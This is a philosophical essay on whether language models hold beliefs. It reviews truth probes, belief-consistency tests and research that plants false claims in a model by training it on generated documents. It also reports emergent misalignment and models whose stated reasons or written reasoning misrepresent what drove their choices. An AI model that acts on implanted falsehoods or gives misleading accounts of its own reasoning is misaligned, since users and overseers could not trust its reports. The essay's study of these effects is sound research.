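Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, holds that whether someone believes something depends on how they are disposed to act, think and feel, not on what goes on underneath. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous tends to say so, avoids wearing them and winces at the sight of them. An alien who did all this would share the belief, however different its insides were. Schwitzgebel argues that these dispositions are what we care about when we ask what people believe. If we reserved "believe" for creatures built like us and invented another word for the alien's state, we would soon need a third word for what the two states have in common, and it would be more useful than either of the others.

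Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience among the dispositions that make up a belief, so on his view a system with no experience could be at best a borderline believer. He doubts that anyone will soon settle whether AI systems are conscious, but expects that people will still need to talk about what these systems will do. He therefore proposes the term "belief*", pronounced "belief-star", for a state that has the behavioural side of belief and makes no claim about consciousness. An LLM has a belief* that the bridge is unsafe only if, among other things, it consistently says so when asked and often uses that information when it is relevant to other questions or tasks. For instance, if someone asks it to plan a route for a heavy lorry, it should avoid the bridge or warn about it.

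Other philosophers hold that belief doesn't require consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) separates theories that define belief by dispositions to act from those that also require dispositions to have experiences, and concludes that AI agents built on language models can have beliefs under almost all the theories it considers. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that LLMs' choices show a weak form of belief, limited to particular kinds of decision. But such findings may establish only belief*. As *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges, a sceptic could agree that one can predict what LLMs do by attributing beliefs to them and still deny that they have any.

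Shevlin, a co-author of Grzankowski's, thinks the sceptic may be using too narrow a concept of belief. He distinguishes "deep" mental states, such as nausea, which depend on particular bodily mechanisms, from "shallow" ones, such as belief, which different mechanisms could produce. Insects and vertebrates detect light by different chemical means, but both can see, so a theory of animal vision would include insects even though a theory of vertebrate vision would not. Similarly, LLMs may lack some features of human belief, such as the discomfort people feel when evidence goes against them, and still share a more general kind of state with us.

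One danger is that the general kind will also include the chess computer. Shevlin replies that a chess computer's "beliefs" concern only chess, whereas an LLM's cover nearly everything people write about, and the LLM can combine them to reach new conclusions. He suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence and how widely it affects reasoning. Ravi could then describe how the chatbot's state resembles Lena's belief without saying the two are the same, but he would still need to decide how much resemblance is enough for the chatbot's state to count as a belief.

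### Whose belief it would be

Even if the chatbot's words express a belief, the belief may not be the LLM's own. Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. If the firm has instructed it to act as a cautious safety officer, it may say "I think this bridge may be unsafe" only because the line suits that character. Users can then interpret the character as they would one in a novel, without supposing that anyone really holds its beliefs.

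Shevlin objects that we understand characters because authors and actors, who do have beliefs, decide what the characters will do. If nothing in the LLM has beliefs, something else must explain why its characters are coherent. Its training on human stories might explain this in part, but he doubts that this training is enough to explain how a system keeps up a consistent role while taking in new information and working with others.

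Jonathan Birch thinks the character users seem to talk to is an illusion. One step of a conversation may run in a data centre in Vancouver and the next in Virginia, so no single system need take part in the whole conversation. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the character belongs to the conversation, not to any one machine. They defend the view that it really has beliefs if we must attribute beliefs to it to predict the conversation efficiently. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also thinks users talk to something tied to a particular conversation, but credits it only with "quasi-beliefs".

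Keeling and Street give the example of two friends who play a queen and a bard in a game of Dungeons and Dragons. It helps to say what the queen wants, but the two players' minds are enough to explain the game, without two more for the characters. Keeling and Street argue that chatbots are different and that the character, not the LLM behind it, has the beliefs. But their example might be turned against them if an LLM turned out to keep track of what is true while playing a character who thinks otherwise, because the LLM would then look more like a player.

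Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found some evidence of this. An LLM playing Aristotle will answer that the Earth does not orbit the Sun. Instructing models to play such roles changed their answers but had little effect on the internal signs of what they represented as true. Some kinds of further training changed those signs more. So the firm's instructions might change the chatbot's verdict on the bridge without changing what, if anything, it believes.

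Ravi could remove the instructions and ask the same question. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *ANIMASK*, using characters in simulated stories. In three out of four choices, the model's default was already something the character would accept. We can't tell from those choices whether the model was following the character or its own default, just as we can't tell from a child's correct prediction about someone with a true belief whether the child considered that belief. Where the model and the character differed, the model was more cautious. If the same is true of reports, a cautious report from the chatbot may reveal no more about its view of this bridge than one from an engineer who writes cautiously about every bridge.

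### Combining analogy with explanation

Negro and Mudrik, in *Extrapolating other consciousnesses*, consider how to reason from typical adult humans to animals, AI systems and other unfamiliar cases. They argue that neither analogy nor inference to the best explanation is enough by itself. An analogy does not tell us which differences between humans and the other system matter. An explanation based on a theory of humans assumes that the theory applies to the other system, which is part of what we want to find out. They recommend combining the two in what they call analogical abduction. Their subject is consciousness, but a version for belief might go as follows:

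- People who think a bridge is unsafe behave in certain ways. For example, they reconsider if the load figures change, and they rely on their verdict when planning a route.
- The chatbot behaves in similar ways.
- We have a good account of how the belief explains this behaviour in people.
- The hypothesis that the chatbot has a similar belief explains its behaviour better than any rival hypothesis does.

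The similarity gives Ravi a reason to consider the hypothesis, and which similarities matter depends on the account of human belief. If that account depends only on how a person's conclusions respond to information and guide action, the chatbot's lack of a brain does not matter. If it also requires conscious experience, the argument cannot succeed until Ravi shows that the chatbot is conscious.

Negro and Mudrik give three reasons why such arguments are harder to make about artificial systems. We share no evolutionary history with them, people dispute whether a machine can be conscious, and developers may have designed them to show the signs we are looking for. The second reason matters less for belief if belief does not require consciousness, but the third matters just as much, because an LLM may show signs of belief only because it was trained on human text. Negro and Mudrik also say that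 nobody knows how much similarity is enough, and that for now these arguments justify taking a hypothesis seriously but not accepting it. Ravi would have to give the chatbot tests that a system merely imitating engineers would probably fail.

### Seeing minds too easily, and refusing to see them

Many people form views about chatbots' minds without such tests. Shevlin cites a 2025 survey by the Collective Intelligence Project of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which roughly a third said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was sentient or conscious. In a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming, about two thirds of participants gave a probability above zero that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. That share would include anyone who answered 1 per cent, so it does not measure how many thought consciousness was likely. Both figures concern consciousness, so neither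 measures how many people think that chatbots have beliefs, which is a more modest claim.

According to the 2025 survey, people were more impressed when a chatbot gradually changed its tone or asked unprompted questions than when it expressed empathy. Shevlin adds that companies deliberately design chatbots to seem human. A user may therefore respond to a chatbot as if it had a mind before considering whether it does. This mistake is different from projecting one's own opinion, and Ravi could make both at once with a chatbot.

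The opposite mistake is to deny that a system has beliefs just because it is unlike oneself. Grzankowski and colleagues call this chauvinism, at least when there is no special reason to think the system's behaviour is misleading. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) recalls an audience member who objected when a speaker referred to LLMs' "beliefs", because it is not clear that LLMs have beliefs as people do. The speaker replied that it is not clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent.

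Ravi would also be reasoning from his own case, and reasoning poorly, if he concluded that the chatbot believes nothing because it is nothing like him. If the two are that different, his own case is no evidence either way about whether it has beliefs, just as a ball drawn from one of Sober's unrelated urns is no evidence about the other. To conclude that it has none, he would need a reason to think that belief requires something that he has and the chatbot lacks. Some philosophers think that consciousness is such a thing. If they are right, Ravi can still say that the chatbot believes* the bridge is unsafe, but only if it gives the same verdict when he rewords the question and takes that verdict into account elsewhere, which a single report cannot show.

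## Measuring what a language model believes

Ravi could ask the chatbot the same question in fifty different ways, or ask someone to examine the numbers inside it while it processes the sentence "The bridge is unsafe". He would learn more from either than from a single report. But to meet the theory-of-mind standard, he would have to show that the belief he attributes to the chatbot depends on the chatbot's information, and that he would still attribute it if he changed his own mind about the bridge.

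This is easier to check with a language model than with Lena. Researchers can restart a conversation with one fact changed and see whether the model's verdict changes. They can also train a model on a claim they know to be false. If their measure of belief then indicates that the model believes the claim, the result does not just reflect their own beliefs.

### How a truth probe works

To learn how likely someone thinks an event is, economists can pay for accurate forecasts. Under one scheme, a person who gives a probability of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. Someone who thinks the chance is 70 per cent expects to earn 79 cents by saying so, but only 75 cents by saying 90 per cent. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this does not work with an LLM, which cannot receive the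 money and may not want it. They also doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in an LLM from its behaviour alone. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, a feature of the model's activity that separates true sentences from false ones and helps determine what the model writes.

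A truth probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to find such a feature. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, in which Levinstein and Herrmann summarised their early tests of these probes, describes the method:

- The researchers collect true and false statements and label each one.
- They feed the statements to the LLM, which converts each word into a long list of numbers and revises the lists in a series of steps called layers.
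- They record the list for the last word at one of the later layers. Information in these models flows only forwards, so the last word's list is the one that can reflect the whole statement.
- They train the probe to predict the labels from the recorded lists. The probe never receives the statements themselves.

The calculation is usually simple. If h is the recorded list, the probe multiplies each number in it by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

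P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best fit the labels. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two, and that training produced weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0. A statement with the list (1.5, 0.5) would get a total of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92. One with the list (−0.5, 1) would get a total of −2 and a probability of 0.12. The weights define a direction in the space of possible lists, and researchers call this direction a truth direction.

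Such probes can be very accurate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that Bürger and colleagues trained on Llama-3-8B, a small model. Using activity from the model's twelfth layer, the probe correctly classified 94 per cent of the unambiguous statements in a test set.

### Whose labels they are

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) says a trained probe can tell whether the LLM "believes" a new statement. But the labels used to train and test the probe record what the researchers believe. A high score shows that something in the model's activity correlates with those labels, but that may not be the model's own view of what is true.

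Researchers need statements whose truth or falsity nobody disputes so that they can label them. On such statements, many other properties coincide with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein mention being true and easy to verify online, being true and believed by most Westerners, and being accepted by scientists. If scientists accept all 500 true statements in a set of 1,000 and none of the false ones, a probe that detects scientific acceptance will score as well as one that detects truth. The two probes would give different answers on a true statement that scientists reject, but the researchers would probably label that statement false.

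The labels therefore affect the scoring as well as the training. If the researchers are wrong about a statement and the model is right, they will mark the probe wrong for reading the model correctly. Ravi would make the same mistake if he judged Lena's honesty by how often he agreed with her.

Once the researchers have trained the probe, its output depends only on the model's activity, so it can classify a statement as true when they think it is false. The labels determine which property the probe learns to detect, but it is difficult to find out what that property is.

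Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, warn that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model. Their example is the model that learned Othello from lists of moves. Researchers got very different results when they described its games by which squares were black or white than when they described them by whose turn it was. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, developed a way to measure how much results depend on such choices. They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, changed the labels to fit a different definition of truth, and measured how far the probe's boundary moved. They applied the method to sixteen models and three subject areas.

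Levinstein and Herrmann showed early on that probes can fail badly on negated statements. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained accurate probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but not on negated ones such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

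A probe that detected only whether words commonly occur together would produce a result like this. "Paris", "capital" and "France" often appear together, whether or not the sentence contains "not". If such a probe labelled about 80 per cent of the plain statements correctly and gave each negated statement the same label as its plain version, it would be right about only 20 per cent of the negated ones. On an equal mixture it would score 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

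Ravi also cannot use "This bridge is unsafe" to train or test a probe, because competent engineers disagree about it. Herrmann and Levinstein say the same about "humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". People most want to know what a model believes about disputed questions, but nobody can check the probe against an agreed answer to those.

### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

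After these failures, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for deciding whether a representation in an LLM is enough like a belief to call it one. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy.** The beliefs that researchers read off should be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answers. A direction that tracked only sentence length would fail this criterion. Beliefs should help explain why LLMs do so well, and mostly false ones would not. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the criterion to Davidson's principle of charity. They considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the model's training, which is closer to Lewis's version, but decided that reasonableness was too hard to test. They apply the accuracy criterion only to settled facts, much as Ravi assumed that the foreman was right about the river, so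 it leaves open whether the model has false beliefs about a disputed bridge.

**Coherence.** The verdicts should be consistent with one another and should not change when a sentence is reworded. Azaria and Mitchell's probes fail this requirement because they cannot handle negation. A representation would also fail if it marked "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false.

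Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that assigns a high probability to its being even should assign a low probability to its being odd. Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea to train probes without labels, so the researchers' opinions did not enter the training. Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes, too, failed on negated sentences. Removing the labels also does not ensure that a probe finds the model's beliefs, because other things can be just as coherent. For example, a direction that tracked what is true in a consistent detective novel would pass the test.

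**Uniformity** means that the same probe should work on different subjects. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded to the earlier failures with better sets of simple statements, but according to Herrmann and Levinstein, they found that the truth direction sometimes differed even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth directions were reliable mainly when a model only had to recall a fact, and failed when judging a statement required the model to compute and store intermediate results. In the bridge example, the chatbot has to calculate its verdict from load figures, so a probe that works perfectly on capital cities may show nothing about what the chatbot concluded.

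Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly for researchers' convenience. A model might represent truth differently for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single probe could read them all.

**Use.** The model should use the representation in deciding what to write. A direction that perfectly separated true statements from false ones would still fail this test if altering it didn't change the output. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. Researchers then shift its internal activity so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler test, in which they altered the supposed truth direction and checked whether the model changed its answers about which statements were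 true. Use is hard to test more widely because what a model writes also depends on what it is trying to do, and it could use true beliefs to deceive people as well as to inform them.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four criteria. They trained probes on the main stream of activity through the layers and on single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Large models distinguished true from false statements well, and shifting their activity along the probes' directions reliably changed what they did. Probes trained on varied data had directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results from single heads were particularly encouraging, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that LLMs can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical theories.

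These results are much better than the early ones, but coherence is still the weakest point, as it was when the first probes failed on negations. The finding about uniformity also depended on training with varied data, so it does not show that a probe will work on kinds of question missing from that data. If a probe meets all four criteria reasonably well, researchers can claim that the model contains something that tracks the truth of the kinds of statement they tested and affects what it writes. Ravi could claim the same about the bridge only if the tests included similar judgements.

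### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede argue that a representation could meet all four criteria without being a belief. It might instead be an acceptance, as when the person in Bratman's example believes a ladder is stable but acts as if it might not be. What someone accepts can also be accurate and fairly coherent, cover many subjects and guide action. We can tell the two apart because belief responds to evidence and otherwise stays much the same across situations, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake.

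Ravi could apply this to the chatbot by giving it the same file and asking about the bridge twice, first for a quiz about local landmarks and then for a report that will decide whether ambulances may cross. If it calls the bridge sound for the quiz and unsafe for the report, its verdict has changed with the stakes even though the evidence is the same, which suggests acceptance rather than belief. A probe trained on isolated true and false sentences has had no chance to learn this difference.

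Other findings also suggest that what a model appears to believe depends on context. Yang (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied models that sometimes retract a wrong answer. The models did so only when their internal activity marked the answer as wrong while they were producing it, and altering that activity changed how often they retracted. Yet this internal "belief" often differed from what the models said when asked about the same facts separately.

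Friedman and Duede compare studying only a model's internals to studying an ostrich feather on its own, from which no one would learn that birds fly. They borrow the comparison from a 2017 neuroscience article by John Krakauer and colleagues. They recommend starting with how a model behaves when researchers vary its training, the wording of requests, its tools and how much of the conversation it retains. They think probes can help, but can provide only a smaller part of the answer.

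One reply is Herrmann and Levinstein's point about limited behaviour, though it has weakened since they made it. They wrote that LLMs do not engage in long-term planning, but many systems built on LLMs now search the web, write and run code, and send emails. A better reply is that behaviour can also mislead. A model that plays a character well enough will behave like someone with that character's beliefs, and evidence from inside the model may then be the only sign that it is acting. Researchers could also use a probe in both the ambulance case and the quiz case and compare the readings. Friedman and Duede could welcome this, since they want to combine behavioural and internal evidence. They are most persuasive about the order of work, because researchers need to know how belief and acceptance differ in behaviour before they can look for the difference inside the model.

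### Predicting one answer from another

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder tested whether attributing a degree of belief to an LLM helps to predict what it will do. They used three kinds of problem:

- whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease
- whether a certain player is the werewolf in a party game with secret roles
- which of two versions of a social science experiment will produce the higher average result

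For each kind, they asked the model 16 questions about each of 500 cases. The model had to give a probability for some questions and make a decision for others. Some of the decision questions were equivalent but worded differently. For example, the model might have to act if the probability was above a third, decide whether to act when missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or decide whether to take a bet at two to one.

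Smolin and Wilder supposed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They then modelled each yes-or-no decision as

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

In a hypothetical example, a model must decide whether to close a bridge, z is its degree of belief that the bridge is unsafe, and α and β are both 2. The model will close the bridge 32 per cent of the time when z is 0.2 and 98 per cent of the time when z is 0.7. Its threshold is z = 0.27, where it is equally likely to close the bridge or leave it open.

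To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder worked out z from a model's answers to the probability questions and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. They remained accurate when the researchers derived the rule linking z to decisions from two of the three subjects and applied it to the third. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Some gave answers that seemed to conflict, such as calling an event 60 per cent likely but refusing a two-to-one bet on it. Even these answers sometimes reflected a single underlying number that the model translated badly into probabilities or bets.

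This method largely avoids the problem with labels. The researchers infer z from the model's answers to other questions, not from whether the patient has kidney disease, so their opinion of the patient does not affect z. Ravi could ask the chatbot a similar set of questions about the bridge and predict the remaining answers from the first few, whatever he thinks of the bridge.

Researchers would still have to establish what the measured degree of belief is about. A model that judged only how ill each patient was in general might give very ill patients a high probability of kidney disease and also recommend testing them. Its answers would be consistent even though it had no separate view about their kidneys. To rule this out, researchers would have to include patients who are very ill but have healthy kidneys. Good predictions justify saying that the model acts as if it had a certain degree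 of belief, at least on problems like these.

### Planting a false belief

The most direct way to separate a model's beliefs from a researcher's is to give the model a false belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, including that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They used an LLM to write textbooks, news articles and other documents set in a world where the claim was true, then trained a second model on 40,000 of them mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They also tried telling the model the claim in a persuasive instruction, and editing the parts of the model associated with particular facts.

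They then tested how deeply the model had taken in the claim. They asked it to write the software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. None of these tasks mentions the claim, but the answers should reflect it if the model believes it. Models that had trained on the documents generally used the planted claims in these tasks. The models also stuck to most of the claims when told that someone had just trained them on something false, and when another LLM argued against the claims for four turns. Letting the models reason for longer made little difference.

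Models that had only received an instruction used the claims too, but often gave them up under pressure. Editing mostly failed to produce anything coherent. Even training on documents did not always work with claims that contradict basic science. When solving physics problems, one model used the false rule that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but it identified the rule as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. On Friedman and Duede's view, this might be acceptance, or it might be a belief that the model has only in some contexts.

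Slocum and colleagues also used truth probes, which they had trained on general knowledge using their own labels. They knew that the planted claims were false, yet in most cases the probes classified the planted claim as true and the correct one as false. The probes therefore passed a kind of false-belief test, because their readings followed what the model had learned rather than what the researchers believed. This is good evidence that a probe can meet the theory-of-mind standard.

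The probes' readings do not prove that they detect belief. The readings were much the same for claims that the model had only received in an instruction and would drop when challenged. The probes may be detecting what the model's training or instructions present as true, even when the model is only weakly committed to it.

The researchers then made the test harder by training new probes to find the planted falsehoods. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, and also tested 20 claims they had not planted. The planted truths serve the same purpose as the true-belief test for children, since a probe that detected only whether a claim had been planted would get them wrong. For each claim, the researchers trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on that one. The probes picked out most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after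 the model's original training ended.

The model did not necessarily disbelieve the claims that the probes detected, since, as Slocum and colleagues write, "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". Researchers who train a probe on their own list of falsehoods will find anything in the model's activity that correlates with that list, which is the labelling problem again. Slocum and colleagues found that their invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and they suspect that the probe relied on this difference.

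Sturgeon and colleagues had a model play historical characters and compared two kinds of statement that are false by modern standards. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that an invisible substance called the aether carries light, but rejected that the Sun orbits the Earth. Because the researchers think all the statements are false, their own opinion cannot explain a difference in results between the two kinds.

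The researchers placed the probe's readings on a scale from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones. Training a large model on 300 answers in character shifted the readings by only 0.05 for statements that the character would have accepted. When the researchers replied that many experts disagreed, the model stood by these statements 14 per cent of the time. A more intensive kind of character training shifted the readings by 0.12, and the model then stood by the statements 62 per cent of the time. The researchers also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. This training shifted the readings for false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56 per cent of the time.

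The comparison is rough because the statements differed, but intensive character training produced about as much stubbornness as emergent misalignment with less than half the internal change. Behaviour alone would make the two seem much more alike than the probes suggest. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend using both behaviour and probes, and acknowledge that their probes may be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is.

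In their tests, instructing a model to play a character had little effect on the readings, but Slocum and colleagues found that a persuasive instruction changed them a lot. This may be because the persuasive instruction told the model what was true instead of giving it a part to play. If so, the chatbot's internal view of the bridge might change if its instructions said that the bearing had failed.

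### What a model says about itself

Ravi can also ask the chatbot what it thinks and why. Its answers are a kind of testimony. Because of its training, he has less reason to trust them than Lena's, but he can test how well they agree with the rest of its behavior.

Smolin and Wilder found that the probabilities a model states are fairly good measures of the degree of belief they inferred from all its answers, especially for highly capable models. The reasons models give seem less reliable. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Gabriel Freedman and Francesca Toni had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. A table rated each option low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model then named the attribute that had mattered most.

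Freedman and Toni used 400 such problems to work out how much weight each model gave each attribute, then used those weights to predict its choices in another 100. Suppose, for example, that the weights are 0.8 for efficacy, 1 for safety and 0.5 for durability. Drug A is one step better on safety, while drug B is two steps better on efficacy and one step better on durability. A gets 1 point and B gets 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.1, so the prediction is B, mainly because of efficacy. If the model chooses B but says that durability mattered most, its stated reason does not match the weights.

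The predicted choice was right 80 per cent of the time, but the attribute the model named matched the predicted one only 61 per cent of the time. The match rate ranged from 37 to 85 per cent, depending on the model and the subject. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, so they were not naming attributes at random. Some mismatches may also be due to errors in the weights, which Freedman and Toni treat as a reconstruction of what drove the choice and not as the truth about it.

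Evans's observation about belief suggests why a model's stated probabilities might be more reliable than its stated reasons. A model only has to consider the patient to estimate how likely kidney disease is, but to explain why it chose a drug, it has to describe its own processing, which it may not have good access to. So if the chatbot says that the bridge is probably unsafe and that the load figures convinced it, Ravi should rely more on the first statement than the second.

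Many LLMs also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not show how they reached the answer. Friedman and Duede note that models' descriptions of their own workings are often misleading. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine an LLM that interviews job candidates and might rely on a candidate's race but give quite different reasons for its recommendation.

Written reasoning is more than testimony, however, because the model produces its answer from text that includes the reasoning. Smolin and Wilder let models reason for a while, then had them continue from the same point several times and compared the results. They found that the models' degrees of belief changed meaningfully as they reasoned. In one of Slocum and colleagues' tests, a model acknowledged in its written reasoning that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but settled on 450°F, which agreed with other evidence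 of what it had learned. Written reasoning can therefore reveal something about a model's beliefs if researchers check it against other evidence.

Ravi can do this without access to the chatbot's internals. If it writes that corrosion in the bearing decided its verdict, he can remove the corrosion from the file, start a new conversation and ask again. If the verdict stays the same, the corrosion was probably not decisive. He can also add a false load figure that would make the bridge unsafe, and see whether the chatbot uses it both to judge the bridge and to plan a lorry's route. If it does, he has evidence that its verdict follows the file, whatever he believes about the bridge himself. But he would also need to vary the stakes before he could say that the chatbot believes the bridge is unsafe, even in Schwitzgebel's limited sense, rather than just treating it as unsafe for a report.
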